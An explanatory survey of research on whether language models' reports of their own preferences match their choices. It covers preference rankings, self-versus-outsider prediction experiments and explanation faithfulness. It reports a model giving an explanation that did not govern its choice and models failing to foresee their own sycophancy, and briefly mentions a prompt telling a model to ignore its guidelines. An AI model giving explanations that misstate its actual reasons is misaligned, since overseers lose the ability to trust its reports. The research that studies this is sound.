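# Accuracy of language models' self-reports about their own preferences

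## How a model's report about its preferences can be checked

A model's report about its preferences can be checked against what it chooses to do. Suppose someone asks a model whether it would rather write four one-sentence metaphors or convert forty temperatures from Fahrenheit to Celsius, and it says it would write the metaphors. The person then opens a new conversation, where the model can't see its earlier answer, and tells it to choose one of the two tasks and do it. The model's answer was right on this occasion only if it now writes the metaphors.

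The answer in the first conversation is a self-report, which is what a model says about its own preferences, choices or tendencies when asked. In this literature, a preference is a stable disposition to choose one thing over another. The term does not imply that the model has feelings or is conscious.

People already rely on models' reports about their preferences. Šekrst (2026) notes in *Who Put the I in AI?* that Anthropic, which makes Claude, has committed to interviewing each model it retires and recording the preferences the model expresses. Theories of ideal reflective agents, meaning agents that can represent, assess and change their own beliefs, preferences or decision rules, often make the much stronger assumption of transparent self-access, which means that the agent knows its own preferences directly, fully and without error.

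### Why a model can talk about itself without knowing itself

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token based on the text so far, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The computation depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, whose values are set in training. In the first phase, pretraining, developers run the model over an enormous quantity of books, web pages and computer code and adjust the weights until it predicts the next token well. The resulting model does little besides continue text. It may well follow a question with another question, because questions often appear in lists.

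Developers then turn the model into an assistant by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on chosen examples, in this case dialogues in which an assistant answers a user well. Usually, people then compare pairs of answers, and the developers train the model to give the kind people prefer. Anthropic's *The persona selection model* describes the result as a character, "the Assistant", whose dialogue the model generates.

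This procedure doesn't require a sentence that begins "I would prefer" to depend on what the model would in fact choose. Šekrst traced where models' sentences about themselves come from by counting phrases in the training text. The words "as an AI language model" never occur in the Pile, an older pretraining collection, and occur about 0.3 times per billion tokens in Dolma, a newer one. In the dialogues that developers used to fine-tune OLMo 2, an openly published model, they occur between 2,400 and 2,900 times per billion. The finished model denied being conscious in 23 of 25 answers when asked directly, but claimed to be conscious in 19 of 25 when the prompt told it to ignore its guidelines. This was a small model and the question concerned consciousness, so the results are weak evidence of how a large commercial assistant would describe its preferences among tasks. But they are a reason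 not to take a model's fluent first-person statements at face value.

Researchers have been able to compare a model's explanation of its arithmetic with the computation itself. In *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Anthropic's researchers followed the computation inside Claude as it added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out the last digit. But when asked how it had got the answer, Claude described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. The researchers suggest that Claude learned to explain sums from explanations people had written, and learned to do sums separately. People make similar mistakes about themselves. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments, reported by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson in 1977, in which people confidently gave reasons for their choices that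 had demonstrably not caused them.

The new conversation in the opening example also matters because a model's earlier answers can affect its later ones. A model's context window is the text it can draw on while it writes, including its own earlier answers. Each new conversation starts with an empty context, although the model's weights stay the same. Within a single chat, a model that has just given an answer tends to stay consistent with it, so Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, require a fresh session for every prompt. If the model makes its choices before it reports its preferences, it can also infer those preferences by reading the choices, as any outsider could. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, kept choices and reports in separate context windows to prevent this.

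### Turning choices into a measured preference

Economists have long distinguished what people say they want from what their choices imply. A model's stated preference is the one it gives in words when asked, and its revealed preference is the one an observer infers from its choices. Researchers disagree somewhat over what counts as a choice. Gu and colleagues first asked models about a general principle, such as whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, and then gave them a story in which a driverless car must swerve or not. They treated the answer to the story as the revealed preference. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, object that the model in such a story controls no car and faces no consequence. In their experiments, the model names its choice on the first line and then has to carry out the task. That seems the better test of a self-report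 about tasks, since such a report is a claim about what the model would do.

A single choice is weak evidence, partly because models have habits unrelated to the tasks, such as favouring an option because of its position. On pairs of occupational tasks, Wang and colleagues estimated that Llama 3.3 70B, a model from Meta, favoured whichever option came first by odds of about 257 to 1. To deal with this, researchers randomise the order or, as in *Social Priors* (2026), run every pair in both orders. They then collect many choices and fit a ranking to them.

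The usual tool is the Bradley–Terry model, which also underlies chess ratings. It gives each task *i* a score uᵢ and sets the probability that the model picks *i* over *j* at

P(i over j) = exp(uᵢ) / (exp(uᵢ) + exp(uⱼ)).

The predicted odds depend only on the difference between the scores. If a model picks metaphors over temperature conversion 75 times in 100, the odds are 3 to 1 and the metaphors score higher by ln 3, or about 1.1. If it also picks conversion over alphabetical sorting at odds of 2 to 1, the formula implies odds of 6 to 1 for metaphors over sorting, or 86%, even if the model has never been offered that pair. A computer searches for the scores that make the observed choices most probable. Wang and colleagues add a term for position, so that a tendency to pick the first option isn't mistaken for a preference for the task. They report scores on the scale used for chess ratings,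 where a task rated 600 points above another has a 97% chance of being chosen over it.

Fitting scores in this way depends on the model's choices being coherent, meaning that one ranking or utility function can represent them. Conflicts such as picking A over B, B over C and C over A make this impossible. Current models' choices are coherent enough for the method to be informative, though far from perfectly coherent.

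The scores also depend on the model's prompt. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) measured the preferences of Google's Gemma-3-27B as an ordinary assistant and again while it played an evil character. The two sets of scores had a correlation of −0.15, meaning that one had a slight tendency to fall as the other rose. A report from the assistant would therefore be a poor guide to the character's choices, but this should not count as a failure of self-knowledge.

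A ranking shows which options a model favours, but not what it favours them for. Plunkett and colleagues measured the second thing. In one of their cases the model chooses a central vacuum system on behalf of the film hero Jason Bourne. One system has 597 air watts of suction and a 45-foot hose, the other 926 air watts and a 31-foot hose, and they differ as well in noise, dirt capacity and filtration. For each of the five attributes the researchers take the difference between the two options and divide it by the attribute's range, which gives d₁ to d₅. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method for yes-or-no outcomes, then finds the weights w₁ to w₅ that best account for a long run of choices under the rule

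P(first option) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + w₅d₅))).

A large positive fitted weight on suction means that more suction strongly raises the chance of a purchase, while a negative weight on noise means that noise lowers it. In a separate context window, the model reports how heavily it weighs each attribute, from −100 to 100. The correlation between the reported and fitted weights measures faithfulness, or how closely the self-report matches the model's actual choices.

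### Comparing the model with an outsider

A model's report about its preferences can match its choices even if the model has no special knowledge of itself. If every assistant picks task A 80% of the time, anyone who predicts that a particular model will pick A is right 80% of the time, including a person who has never used that model.

A model could predict many of its own answers by always guessing its most common answer to that type of question, regardless of the particular prompt. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) uses this strategy as a baseline. If a model completes number sequences with an even number 80% of the time, always guessing "even" scores 80%, and a model that predicts its own completions no better than that fails the test.

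Beating this baseline does not show that a model knows its own preferences, because models tend to have similar ones. Across the 20 models that Wang and colleagues tested, pairs of models ranked ten categories of question similarly, with a median rank correlation of 0.79. The correlation was lower for individual occupational tasks, at 0.46. A model could therefore describe its own choices fairly well just by knowing what AI assistants generally like. Blandfort and Pawar (2026) complain in *Strangers to Themselves* that earlier comparisons of statements with behaviour could not distinguish this general knowledge from self-knowledge, because they lacked a predictor that does not query the model under test.

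They also estimate how much of the reliable variation in a model's behaviour is specific to that model. They correlate its measured behaviour with the average behaviour of other models, divide by the highest correlation that noise in the measurements would allow, square the result and subtract it from 1. The share was about 0.04 for which school and university subjects a model finds hard, where models nearly all agree, and about 0.97 for whether a model keeps to a company's policy while acting as the company's agent. A model could therefore predict very well which subjects it finds hard without knowing anything specific to itself.

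Researchers look for privileged access, a way of knowing about oneself that an outsider with the same external information does not have. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, which a person can notice without watching their own behaviour. The paper also describes a case in which a model only appeared to have privileged access. A model can often say correctly whether its "temperature", a setting that controls how random its word choices are, is high or low. But a different model shown the same prompt and text does equally well, and when the prompt asks for a "crazy" sentence, the first model tends to report a high temperature whatever the setting.

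The standard test builds the outsider into the experiment. In self-prediction a model forecasts its own behaviour on a prompt without first producing that behaviour. In cross-prediction another model forecasts the same behaviour. Researchers fine-tune both on the same record of what the target model did, and test both on prompts that the record does not contain. The self-prediction advantage is

accuracy of self-prediction − accuracy of cross-prediction,

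for the same target model. Since both forecasters have learned from the same evidence, as *Would this change your answer?* (2026) puts the reasoning, a model with privileged access should come out ahead.

An example with invented numbers shows what the subtraction removes. A model faces 200 pairs of tasks. In 100 of them, one task is creative and the other tedious, and the model picks the creative one 80 times, as any assistant would. In the other 100, it chooses between two subjects for a poem. Other assistants don't share its preferences among these subjects, and overall it picks the first and second options equally often.

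| Forecaster | Creative or tedious (shared preference) | Subject of a poem (idiosyncratic preference) | All 200 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonest answer | 80% | 50% | 65% |
| Another model, trained on the record | 80% | 60% | 70% |
| The model itself | 80% | 75% | 77.5% |
| Self-prediction advantage | 0 points | 15 points | 7.5 points |

The model's forecasts are more accurate on the shared preference, but all the evidence of self-knowledge comes from the poems. The other model scores above the 50% expected from guessing because it has learned some of the pattern from the record. With a longer record, it might also reach 75%. The first model would then have no advantage, even though its forecasts of itself would be as accurate as before.

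The size of a model's advantage over an outside predictor depends on how good the predictor is and what it has seen. Binder and colleagues account for this in their definition of introspection. A model knows a fact by introspection if it reports the fact correctly and a stronger model, given the first model's training data and the same question, does not. They found evidence of introspection by this definition in 2024, on simple tasks. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) defines introspection more strictly. It requires both privileged access and that the model represent its own internal states as such, which an accuracy score cannot establish.

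A self-report is grounded if the same internal process that produces the model's choices also produces the report. A report can be accurate without being grounded. Plunkett and colleagues trained models to choose according to particular weights and then asked the models for those weights. They acknowledge that the training may have taught the models to report the weights as well as use them, without the models introspecting.

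## The 2024 experiment that set a model against an outsider trained on its record

Most later tests of whether models have privileged access borrow their design from *Looking Inward*, which Binder and colleagues released in October 2024 and presented in 2025 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. The paper compares how well a model predicts itself with how well another model predicts it. Saurav Kadavath and colleagues made a similar comparison in 2022 and found some evidence that a model judges the limits of its own knowledge better than a second model trained on the same data does. Binder and colleagues asked about behaviour instead, including a few kinds of choice that might count as preferences.

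The 2024 paper defines introspection as access to facts about oneself that cannot be derived, logically or by induction, from one's training data alone. This excludes a model's report that the second digit of 9 × 4 is 6, which many other models could work out too. It also excludes GPT-4o's report that it is GPT-4o and that OpenAI made it. That statement is true and about itself, but the model probably learned it from fine-tuning examples or from its prompt. The definition rules out certain sources but does not specify how a model must access a fact.

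Taken literally, the definition would be almost impossible to satisfy, because anyone with the training data, the random starting weights and enough computing power could recreate the model and get any of its answers. Under the measurable version, the only test is whether a stronger model given the same data reports the fact. The experiment relaxes the definition further by giving the outsider thousands of examples of the first model's behaviour instead of its full training data. Binder and colleagues assume these examples are about as useful for this purpose.

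### What the models had to predict

Each question begins with an ordinary prompt, such as one asking for the next country after Laos, Peru and Fiji. In one conversation the model answers it, perhaps with "Togo". In a separate conversation the researchers write "Suppose you were asked the following", repeat the prompt, and ask what the second character of the response would be. If the answer was "Togo", the correct prediction is "o". The researchers collect the actual answers at temperature 0, where the model always picks its most probable token, so each question has one correct prediction.

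The researchers ask about a property of the model's answer, such as its second character, so that the model has to predict the answer. If they asked "What would you answer?", the model could ignore those words, respond to the prompt as usual and be right. To give the second character when its answer would be "Togo", the model has to arrive at the word without writing it and then pick out the "o".

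For a similar reason, the models are not allowed to write out their reasoning before answering. A model that could do so would write "Togo" and copy its second letter, producing the behaviour instead of predicting it. Without written reasoning, the model has to do both steps in a single forward pass, which is one run through its layers of computation to produce the next token. Binder and colleagues regard this as the stricter test and leave written reasoning to later work.

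The experiment used twelve sets of prompts. Six supplied the training examples: Wikipedia sentences to complete, sequences of countries, sequences of colours, school science questions, and two sets of choices about gaining wealth and gaining power. The other six appeared only in the tests: story sentences, sequences of animals, sequences of English words, harder exam questions, choices between short-term and long-term benefit, and choices about self-preservation. The properties to predict included the answer's first few characters and words, whether it starts with a vowel, whether a number is even, and whether the answer is one of a given pair of options. Only one property, whether the chosen option fits a description such as "wealth-seeking", concerns anything like a preference.

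### The main comparison

Without special training, models predicted their own behaviour poorly. GPT-4o was right 32.6% of the time, Meta's Llama 70B 26.4% and OpenAI's older GPT-3.5 16.3%, which is roughly what a model would score by always guessing its most common answer. This was partly because the untrained models declined about half of the hypothetical questions, often saying that a language model can't predict what it would have said, and the researchers counted every refusal as an error. But most models' predictions also matched their own behaviour hardly better than they matched the behaviour of other models. Llama 70B and GPT-4o were exceptions, and only GPT-4o scored slightly above the baseline of always guessing the most common answer.

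To train Llama 70B, the researchers recorded its answers and turned them into about 30,000 examples, each pairing a hypothetical question with the correct property. Fine-tuning Llama on these examples slightly changed its ordinary answers, so the researchers recorded them again and fine-tuned GPT-4o on the new record, using the same number and mix of examples. This should have favoured GPT-4o a little, since it learned from the exact behaviour it would have to predict. Both models then predicted the fine-tuned Llama's answers on the six sets of prompts that neither had trained on.

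Llama predicted its own behavior with 48.5% accuracy and GPT-4o predicted Llama's with 31.8%, a self-prediction advantage of 16.7 points, even though GPT-4o was the more capable model. The researchers then swapped the roles. GPT-4o predicted itself with 49.4% accuracy and Llama predicted GPT-4o with 36.6%, an advantage of 12.8 points. If one model were simply the better predictor, it should have won both times. GPT-4 also predicted itself better than outsiders did. GPT-3.5's advantage was statistically significant but only 0.8 points, and it had none on the sets of prompts used in training.

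The average accuracy of just under 50% for a model predicting itself is hard to judge on its own, because it covers questions of very different difficulty. A guess would be right half the time about whether a number is even, but almost never about the third word of a sentence. After training, GPT-4o correctly predicted whether its answer would be one of two given options 92.3% of the time, and the third word of its answer 8.8% of the time.

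Training the outsider on more examples did not close the gap. When Binder and colleagues trained GPT-4o to predict Llama, its accuracy rose from 30.8% after 1,000 examples to 35.2% after 10,000, then levelled off at 35.1% after 30,000. The last two figures are slightly higher than the 31.8% in the main comparison, but still more than 13 points below Llama's own 48.5%. Changing the wording of the questions also made little difference. The questions had asked the outsider what "you" would say, although the correct answers described a different model. Replacing "you" with "another model" raised GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting GPT-4 only from 34.9% to 35.7%, against 48.6% for GPT-4 itself. The researchers also checked whether fine-tuning had merely made the models' answers less varied and so easier to predict. The results held when they resampled the prompts to make the variety of answers similar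 before and after training.

These checks make it unlikely that a careless set-up caused the gap, but they don't show that every outsider would have failed. The levelling-off near 35% applies to GPT-4o fine-tuned in this way, and an outsider whose behaviour was closer to Llama's might have done better. Later researchers took up this objection. Blandfort and Pawar also argue that a model fine-tuned on a finite record is a weaker control than one based directly on how other models behave.

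### Calibration and changed behaviour

Two further tests looked for signs that the models used information beyond the record. One measured calibration, which is how closely predicted probabilities match actual frequencies. Suppose that, when asked to name an animal, a model says "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. If perfectly calibrated, it would predict that the second character of its answer has a 70% chance of being "a" and a 30% chance of being "e". The training examples contained only the most probable answer to each prompt, so they didn't show how often the model would give a different one.

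For each of 1,000 prompts, Binder and colleagues sampled the model's answer and its forecast 20 times each at temperature 1, where its choice of words varies. They measured the average gap between the actual and forecast frequencies. When Llama predicted the second character of the animal names it would give, the gap was 8.7 percentage points, down from 23.0 before training. GPT-4o, trained on Llama's record, had a gap of 21.3. Llama's forecasts were also close for its second and third most likely answers, which it had never seen in training. This is hard to explain if Llama only learned the record, because the record did not contain the frequencies.

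The other test changed a model's behaviour to see whether its forecasts would change too. The researchers took the GPT-4o that they had trained to predict itself and fine-tuned it again on 1,000 ordinary answers written by Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. None of these examples asked a hypothetical question. On other prompts where the fine-tuning had changed GPT-4o's answer, its forecasts matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7%. If it had relied on a description of itself memorised in the first round of training, it should have kept predicting its old answers.

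GPT-4 gave a clearer result, with 33.6% of forecasts matching the new behaviour and 12.2% the old. Llama's result was weaker, at 30.4% and 19.5%. The models lost the ability to predict themselves when the researchers used more of Claude's answers. The test also did not include an outsider. Binder and colleagues call the evidence indirect, and it depends on their argument that another model trained on the same 1,000 answers would probably not have changed in the same way.

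This experiment is the closest in *Looking Inward* to the case of an agent that revises its own preferences. Such an agent needs to update its self-knowledge after each revision, or it will go on correcting preferences it no longer has. GPT-4o's self-knowledge did update to some extent, but most of its forecasts on the changed prompts were still wrong about the new behaviour.

### Choices about money, time and survival

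Second characters and even numbers are useful test material because anyone can check them, but they aren't preferences. The closest items to preferences are questions about business and personal decisions. In a wealth-seeking item, a company can raise its prices significantly, and the model chooses between going ahead and objecting that this is unfair to customers. In the hypothetical version, the model predicts whether it would pick the more wealth-seeking option. In a short-term item, the model can choose to boost this quarter's profits by cutting corners on quality. In a survival item, the choice is between looking after oneself in a disaster and taking risks to help other people.

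Binder and colleagues combine items such as wealth-seeking and short-term choices under the label "ethical stance" and give no separate accuracy for either. The wealth and power items were used in training, so the accuracy figures on unfamiliar material cover short-term and survival choices together.

| Choice questions, combined | GPT-4o | Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of self-prediction before training | 78.0% | 60.4% |
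| Accuracy of self-prediction after training | 86.8% | 72.7% |
| Calibration gap before training | 45.6 points | 24.8 points |
| Calibration gap when the model predicts itself | 6.9 points | 25.3 points |
| Calibration gap when the other model predicts it | 42.4 points | 19.5 points |
| Forecasts that match the new behaviour, after the change | 76.0% | 61.3% |
| Forecasts that match the old behaviour, after the change | 24.0% | 38.7% |

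The accuracies are high compared with the overall averages, but they are easy to overrate. The questions are yes-or-no, so random guessing would be right half the time. A model that turns down the short-term option in nearly every case can also be right nearly every time by predicting "no", whatever the details. The comparison with an outsider would be more informative, but Binder and colleagues show it for these questions only as bars in a chart, without percentages. They state that for GPT-4o, GPT-4 and Llama 70B, the advantage over the outsider holds across most sets of prompts and most properties.

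The calibration results differ between the two models. GPT-4o forecast the frequencies of its own choices far better than Llama forecast them. Llama forecast its own choices slightly worse than GPT-4o forecast them, and training had not improved Llama's forecasts of itself. On the questions that most resemble preferences, only GPT-4o had a calibration advantage over the outsider, and it was large. The average over all properties does not show this difference between the models.

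When a yes-or-no answer has changed, every forecast matches either the new answer or the old one, so random guessing would match each 50% of the time. GPT-4o's forecasts matched its new answers 76% of the time, but that figure could be inflated. Imitating Claude may have moved most of GPT-4o's choices in the same direction, such as away from short-term gain, and a model that then always predicted "no" would also score well. The researchers therefore rebalanced the test so that always guessing the most common answer would work equally well for the old and new behaviour. GPT-4o's forecasts then matched its new choices 69.4% of the time and its old ones 30.6%, a smaller effect but still above chance.

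Wang and colleagues' objection to story-based choices applies here too, because the model does not run the company and its answer has no consequences. GPT-4o was mostly predicting which opinion it would give. This still tests self-prediction, but it is a poor substitute for testing whether a model knows which tasks it would take on.

### Self-simulation

Binder and colleagues suggest that the models succeed by self-simulation, in which a model computes the response it would give and then extracts the property it was asked about. Suppose a model is asked for the second character of its response to the prompt "Near the summits of Mount". Its earlier layers might compute the word it would have written, perhaps "Fuji", just as they would if it were completing the sentence. Later layers would then extract the "u", and the model would output only that letter.

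Several of the results fit the self-simulation account. If the model computes the probabilities of its possible answers and then extracts their second characters, its forecasts should be calibrated even without any training on frequencies. If later fine-tuning changes how the model computes its answers, the simulation should change too. The errors also fit. Llama predicted the first character of its answer with 63.7% accuracy, the second with 47.7% and the third with 30.0%. For words, its accuracy fell from 67.3% for the first to 12.2% for the second and 6.1% for the third. A model computes its first word in one forward pass but normally computes its third only after it has written the first two, so predicting the third in a single pass requires much more simulation. This evidence is circumstantial, because Binder and colleagues did not trace the computation inside any model, and they describe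 self-simulation as speculation.

The same process may be only two-step reasoning about countries, with no reasoning by the model about itself. Fine-tuning may teach the model to ignore the words "Suppose you were asked", so that it answers the question "What is the second letter of the next country in this list?" GPT-4o's answer to that question would naturally agree with GPT-4o's choice of country more often than Llama's answer would.

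By Binder and colleagues' definition this would still be introspection, because the model reports a fact about its own behaviour that the outsider can't. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that models predict themselves better than other models do, and attributes this to privileged access to the abstractions they have learned. But it concludes that such results do not demonstrate any explicit awareness of the model's own processing. Singh and colleagues' stricter definition requires a model to represent its own processing, and they likewise hold that self-simulation would give a model privileged access without such a representation.

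Even if a model is only simulating itself, its self-reports about preferences would be quite valuable. A person can learn something about their values by imagining a hard choice and noticing what they would do. Similarly, a model that forecasts its choice by running the process that makes the choice gives a grounded report, because the same process produces both. But each simulation produces only one choice. To report truthfully that it generally favours long-term benefit, a model would have to generalise from many such choices or know its tendency in some other way. Binder and colleagues acknowledge that models may be able to predict what they would do in concrete scenarios but not to state more general objectives by introspection. Blandfort and Pawar likewise distinguish simulating an answer to a single prompt from predicting behaviour across different contexts, which is what they test.

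### Where the advantage disappeared

Models did badly whenever a prediction depended on a long answer. They could not reliably predict the name of the main character in a story they would write, how many words they would use, or whether their review of a film would be favourable. Most did no better than if they had always guessed their most common answer. Binder and colleagues reasonably left these properties out of the main comparison, because there is no advantage to measure when nobody can predict the outcome. As a result, the averages cover questions chosen partly because models could answer them.

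Most models also failed to predict their own sycophancy, the tendency to go along with what the user seems to think. This failure deserves attention because people would want a model to report that tendency, unlike the second letter of a country's name. On the related question of how hints in a prompt affect a model's answers, *Would this change your answer?* notes that Binder and colleagues found no privileged access, while Li and colleagues found it in 2026.

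The researchers also tested whether training a model to predict its own answers improves its self-knowledge more broadly. They compared the self-trained GPT-4o with a control version of GPT-4o trained on similar tasks with worked examples in the prompt, so that it could learn the tasks without introspection. The self-trained model was right 51.9% of the time about whether a suggestion in the prompt had biased its answer, against 50% for the control. It was right 54.3% of the time about whether it would change its answer if the user asked "Are you sure?", against 50%. It did worse than the control at predicting whether its answer to an exam question would be correct, at 50.7% against 55%.

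Results were similar on the Situational Awareness Dataset, which tests what models know about themselves and their circumstances. The self-trained model scored 0.48 overall and the control 0.49. The exception was predicting its own next tokens, where the self-trained model scored 0.41 and the control 0.26, but that task is nearly the same as the training. The self-trained model also did poorly at coordinating with a copy of itself, a task in which both copies must settle on the same answer without communicating. Training on letters and numbers thus gives little reason to trust a model's account of its biases or motives. Binder and colleagues write that the ability they found lacks practical applications in its present form.

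The same comparison has had mixed results for other kinds of self-report. *Would this change your answer?* describes training two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to judge claims about their own and each other's behaviour. Both improved greatly with training, but each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other did. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) compares explanations instead of forecasts. A separate model reads an explanation of what the target model did, then predicts the target's behaviour on further questions. It predicted better from the target's own explanations than from those of other models, including stronger ones. Some of this advantage may come from the target's access to its own written reasoning, which the other models did not see. But Google's Gemma 3 models, which do not write out such reasoning beforehand, also had an advantage.

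## Whether the advantage is self-knowledge or similarity

In the 2024 experiment, Llama 70B predicted its own answers better than GPT-4o did, although GPT-4o had been trained on thousands of them. Binder and colleagues concluded that Llama has access to information about itself that GPT-4o lacks. But the two models differ in their training text, design and fine-tuning, and these differences alone could make GPT-4o a poor predictor of Llama. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) object in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* that a model may predict itself best only because no other model is as similar to it.

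An identical twin who grew up in the same house would probably predict a person's answers better than a stranger who had read the person's diary. If the person can't predict their own answers better than the twin can, then doing better than the stranger is weak evidence that they have a special view of their own mind. GPT-4o was in the stranger's position when it predicted Llama's behavior, because it had seen examples of that behavior but was not a near-copy of Llama.

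### Comparing a model with its relatives

Song and colleagues looked for an advantage that similarity could not explain. They tested 21 open-weight models with 1.5 billion to 405 billion parameters, including some that differ only in the random seed used for training. For pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical detail, they computed how much more probable each model makes one sentence than the other. They also asked each model which sentence is better English. Then, for every pairing of a model A with a model B, they correlated A's answers with B's probabilities. If A has access to its own probabilities, this correlation should be clearly higher when B is A itself than when B is a close relative. But A's answers matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of a version trained from a different seed, a version with different fine-tuning or another model of the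 same family. The correlation was significantly lower only for unrelated models, and only by 0.03. The researchers found no extra effect of being the same model in a regression that controlled for the measured similarity between models, or in a second experiment on choosing the next word.

In the grammar experiment, the correlation between a model's answers and its own probabilities never exceeded 0.25. The models answered most of the grammar questions correctly, so misunderstanding does not explain the low correlation. They seem to have answered from general knowledge of English grammar, which is largely separate from the probabilities they use when writing.

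The regression is weaker evidence than it looks, because it would find no same-model effect even if a model had perfect access to its own probabilities. The model's answers in words would then track those probabilities exactly, so they would correlate with any other model's probabilities just as strongly as its own probabilities do. Resemblance between the models would therefore account for every correlation. The comparison with related models is more informative, at least for models of the same family, whose probabilities did differ measurably from the model's own.

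These results don't refute the 2024 experiment. Song and colleagues used models that had not been trained in self-prediction, and Binder and colleagues had also found little advantage in such models. Song and colleagues acknowledge that their result is null and that larger, closed models might do better. Their work does show that a comparison with an outsider needs to control for resemblance. The 2024 experiment did so only by giving both models the same record.

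Binder and colleagues' results include a partial control. GPT-4o and GPT-4 come from the same developer, yet GPT-4o predicted GPT-4 about as poorly as it predicted Llama. If similarity fully explained the advantage, GPT-4o should have predicted GPT-4 more accurately than Llama. The comparison isn't conclusive, because the degree of internal similarity between the two models is not public.

A lack of resemblance doesn't always produce an advantage either. The two small models in *Would this change your answer?* that showed no advantage over each other are unrelated. They had to judge whether an edit to a prompt would change what a model did, such as whether renaming a function's inputs would stop the model from misdescribing the function. Each could read the original prompt and response before answering, and with that much evidence, being the model in question didn't help.

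The objection is also weaker if models predict themselves by self-simulation. A sibling with nearly the same weights could simulate its own answer and would usually be right about the target too. Its success would show that it has nearly the same access as the target. The target could still have access to its own processing, just as a person could still introspect even if the twin predicted them correctly. Someone who wants to know what a model prefers could then do about as well by asking its sibling.

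### Explanations from the model and from others

Two studies from 2026 found an advantage in models that nobody had trained to predict themselves. The larger is the study of explanations, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. A model reads, for example, a description of an employee, says whether that person is likely to leave the company soon, and explains its answer. A second model, the predictor, then has to say how the first will answer about another employee whose record differs in one or two respects. It makes this prediction once without the explanation and once with it. The researchers measure the share of the predictor's errors that the explanation removes:

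(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

One study covered 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions on subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. Predictors were right about GPT-5.2 in 72.5% of cases without its explanations and 82.1% with them, so the explanations removed about 35% of the errors. The share of errors removed ranged from 11% to 37%.

Any sensible explanation might help a predictor, whichever model wrote it. The researchers therefore replaced each explanation with one by a model from a different family that had given the same answer. They also left out predictors related to the model that wrote the explanation.

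| Family of the target model | Errors removed by its own explanations | Errors removed by other families' explanations | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

All five differences are statistically significant but small. Without explanations, the predictors were wrong a little under 30% of the time, so the differences amount to roughly 0.5 to 1.2 percentage points of accuracy. Explanations from other families also contained most of what helped the predictors. The advantage doesn't seem to depend on a model reading back its own written reasoning. With reasoning switched off, GPT-5.2's explanations of its own answers still removed 8.9 percentage points more of the errors than Claude Sonnet 4.5's explanations did, and Claude's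 explanations of its own answers removed 3.4 points more than GPT-5.2's did.

Similarity could plausibly account for the advantage. The researchers excluded related models, so no substitute explanation came from a model that closely resembled the target. Each substitute also explained another model's own answer, and that model may have reached the same answer as the target for different reasons. In one case, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would leave. GPT-5.2 stressed the employee's short tenure, while Claude cited low pay, an entry-level post, age and education. The two models disagreed about a second employee, who had more education and had stayed longer. All five predictors were right when they read the target's own explanation and wrong when they read the other model's.

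This result is expected if each model described its own criteria fairly accurately and the criteria differed. It is good evidence that explanations contain information specific to a model, or at least to its family. The researchers also conclude that self-explanations reveal information an external observer cannot get, but their design does not show this, because it did not include an outsider who had studied GPT-5.2's past answers before trying to explain the new one.

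The results were weakest for the questions closest to preferences, which were dilemmas about whom a driverless car should hit. Explanations removed only 6% of predictors' errors on these. A model's own explanations were 0.9 points better than those from models in other families, compared with 4.6 points for questions about whether breast cancer would return. The Gemma models' explanations of their choices in the dilemmas made the predictors less accurate.

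One answer from GPT-5.2 shows how a self-report can mislead. The model had to choose between letting a car go straight, which would kill four men, and making it swerve, which would kill four women. It let the car go straight and explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve and kill the men, so the stated principle did not govern its choice. A preference for sparing women would account for both answers, but the explanation did not mention such a preference.

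### Predictions without training

*Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav et al., 2026) tested models including GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B and several versions of Gemini on the 796-item Introspect-Bench. Depending on the item, a model has to predict a particular word of its own answer, predict how it would resolve an ethical dilemma after reasoning about it, work out which of several similar questions had produced an answer, or guess a secret word from clues it wrote in another conversation. The researchers compared each model's score on its own behaviour with other models' average score on that same behaviour. Models scored higher on their own behaviour than other models did, and chance alone would produce a difference this large only about 2% of the time.

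This is close to what the similarity objection predicts. The other models had not been trained on any record of the target's behaviour, and averaging their scores combines models related to the target with unrelated ones. The models included GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini and three versions of Gemini, so Naphade and colleagues could have checked whether related models predict each other better than unrelated ones do, but they report only the averages. Their main table of scores also has an unexplained row labelled "Self Introspection", which makes it hard to tell how large the advantage is on each task.

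The dilemmas are the most relevant items for preferences. Naphade and colleagues generated 750 and kept the 196 on which three other models disagreed most, so that a model could not succeed just by knowing the usual answer. A model first reasons through a dilemma ten times and states how likely it is to choose each option. In separate runs, without written reasoning, it predicts what it would conclude after reasoning, or simply gives an immediate answer. The researchers measure the distance between the reasoned probabilities p and the others q by

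KL(p, q) = Σ p log(p/q),

which is zero when the two match. Suppose, with invented numbers, that after reasoning a model chooses the first option with 80% probability. A prediction of 70% has a distance of 0.03 and an immediate answer of 40% has a distance of 0.33. GPT-5.2's predictions were much closer to its reasoned choices than its immediate answers were.

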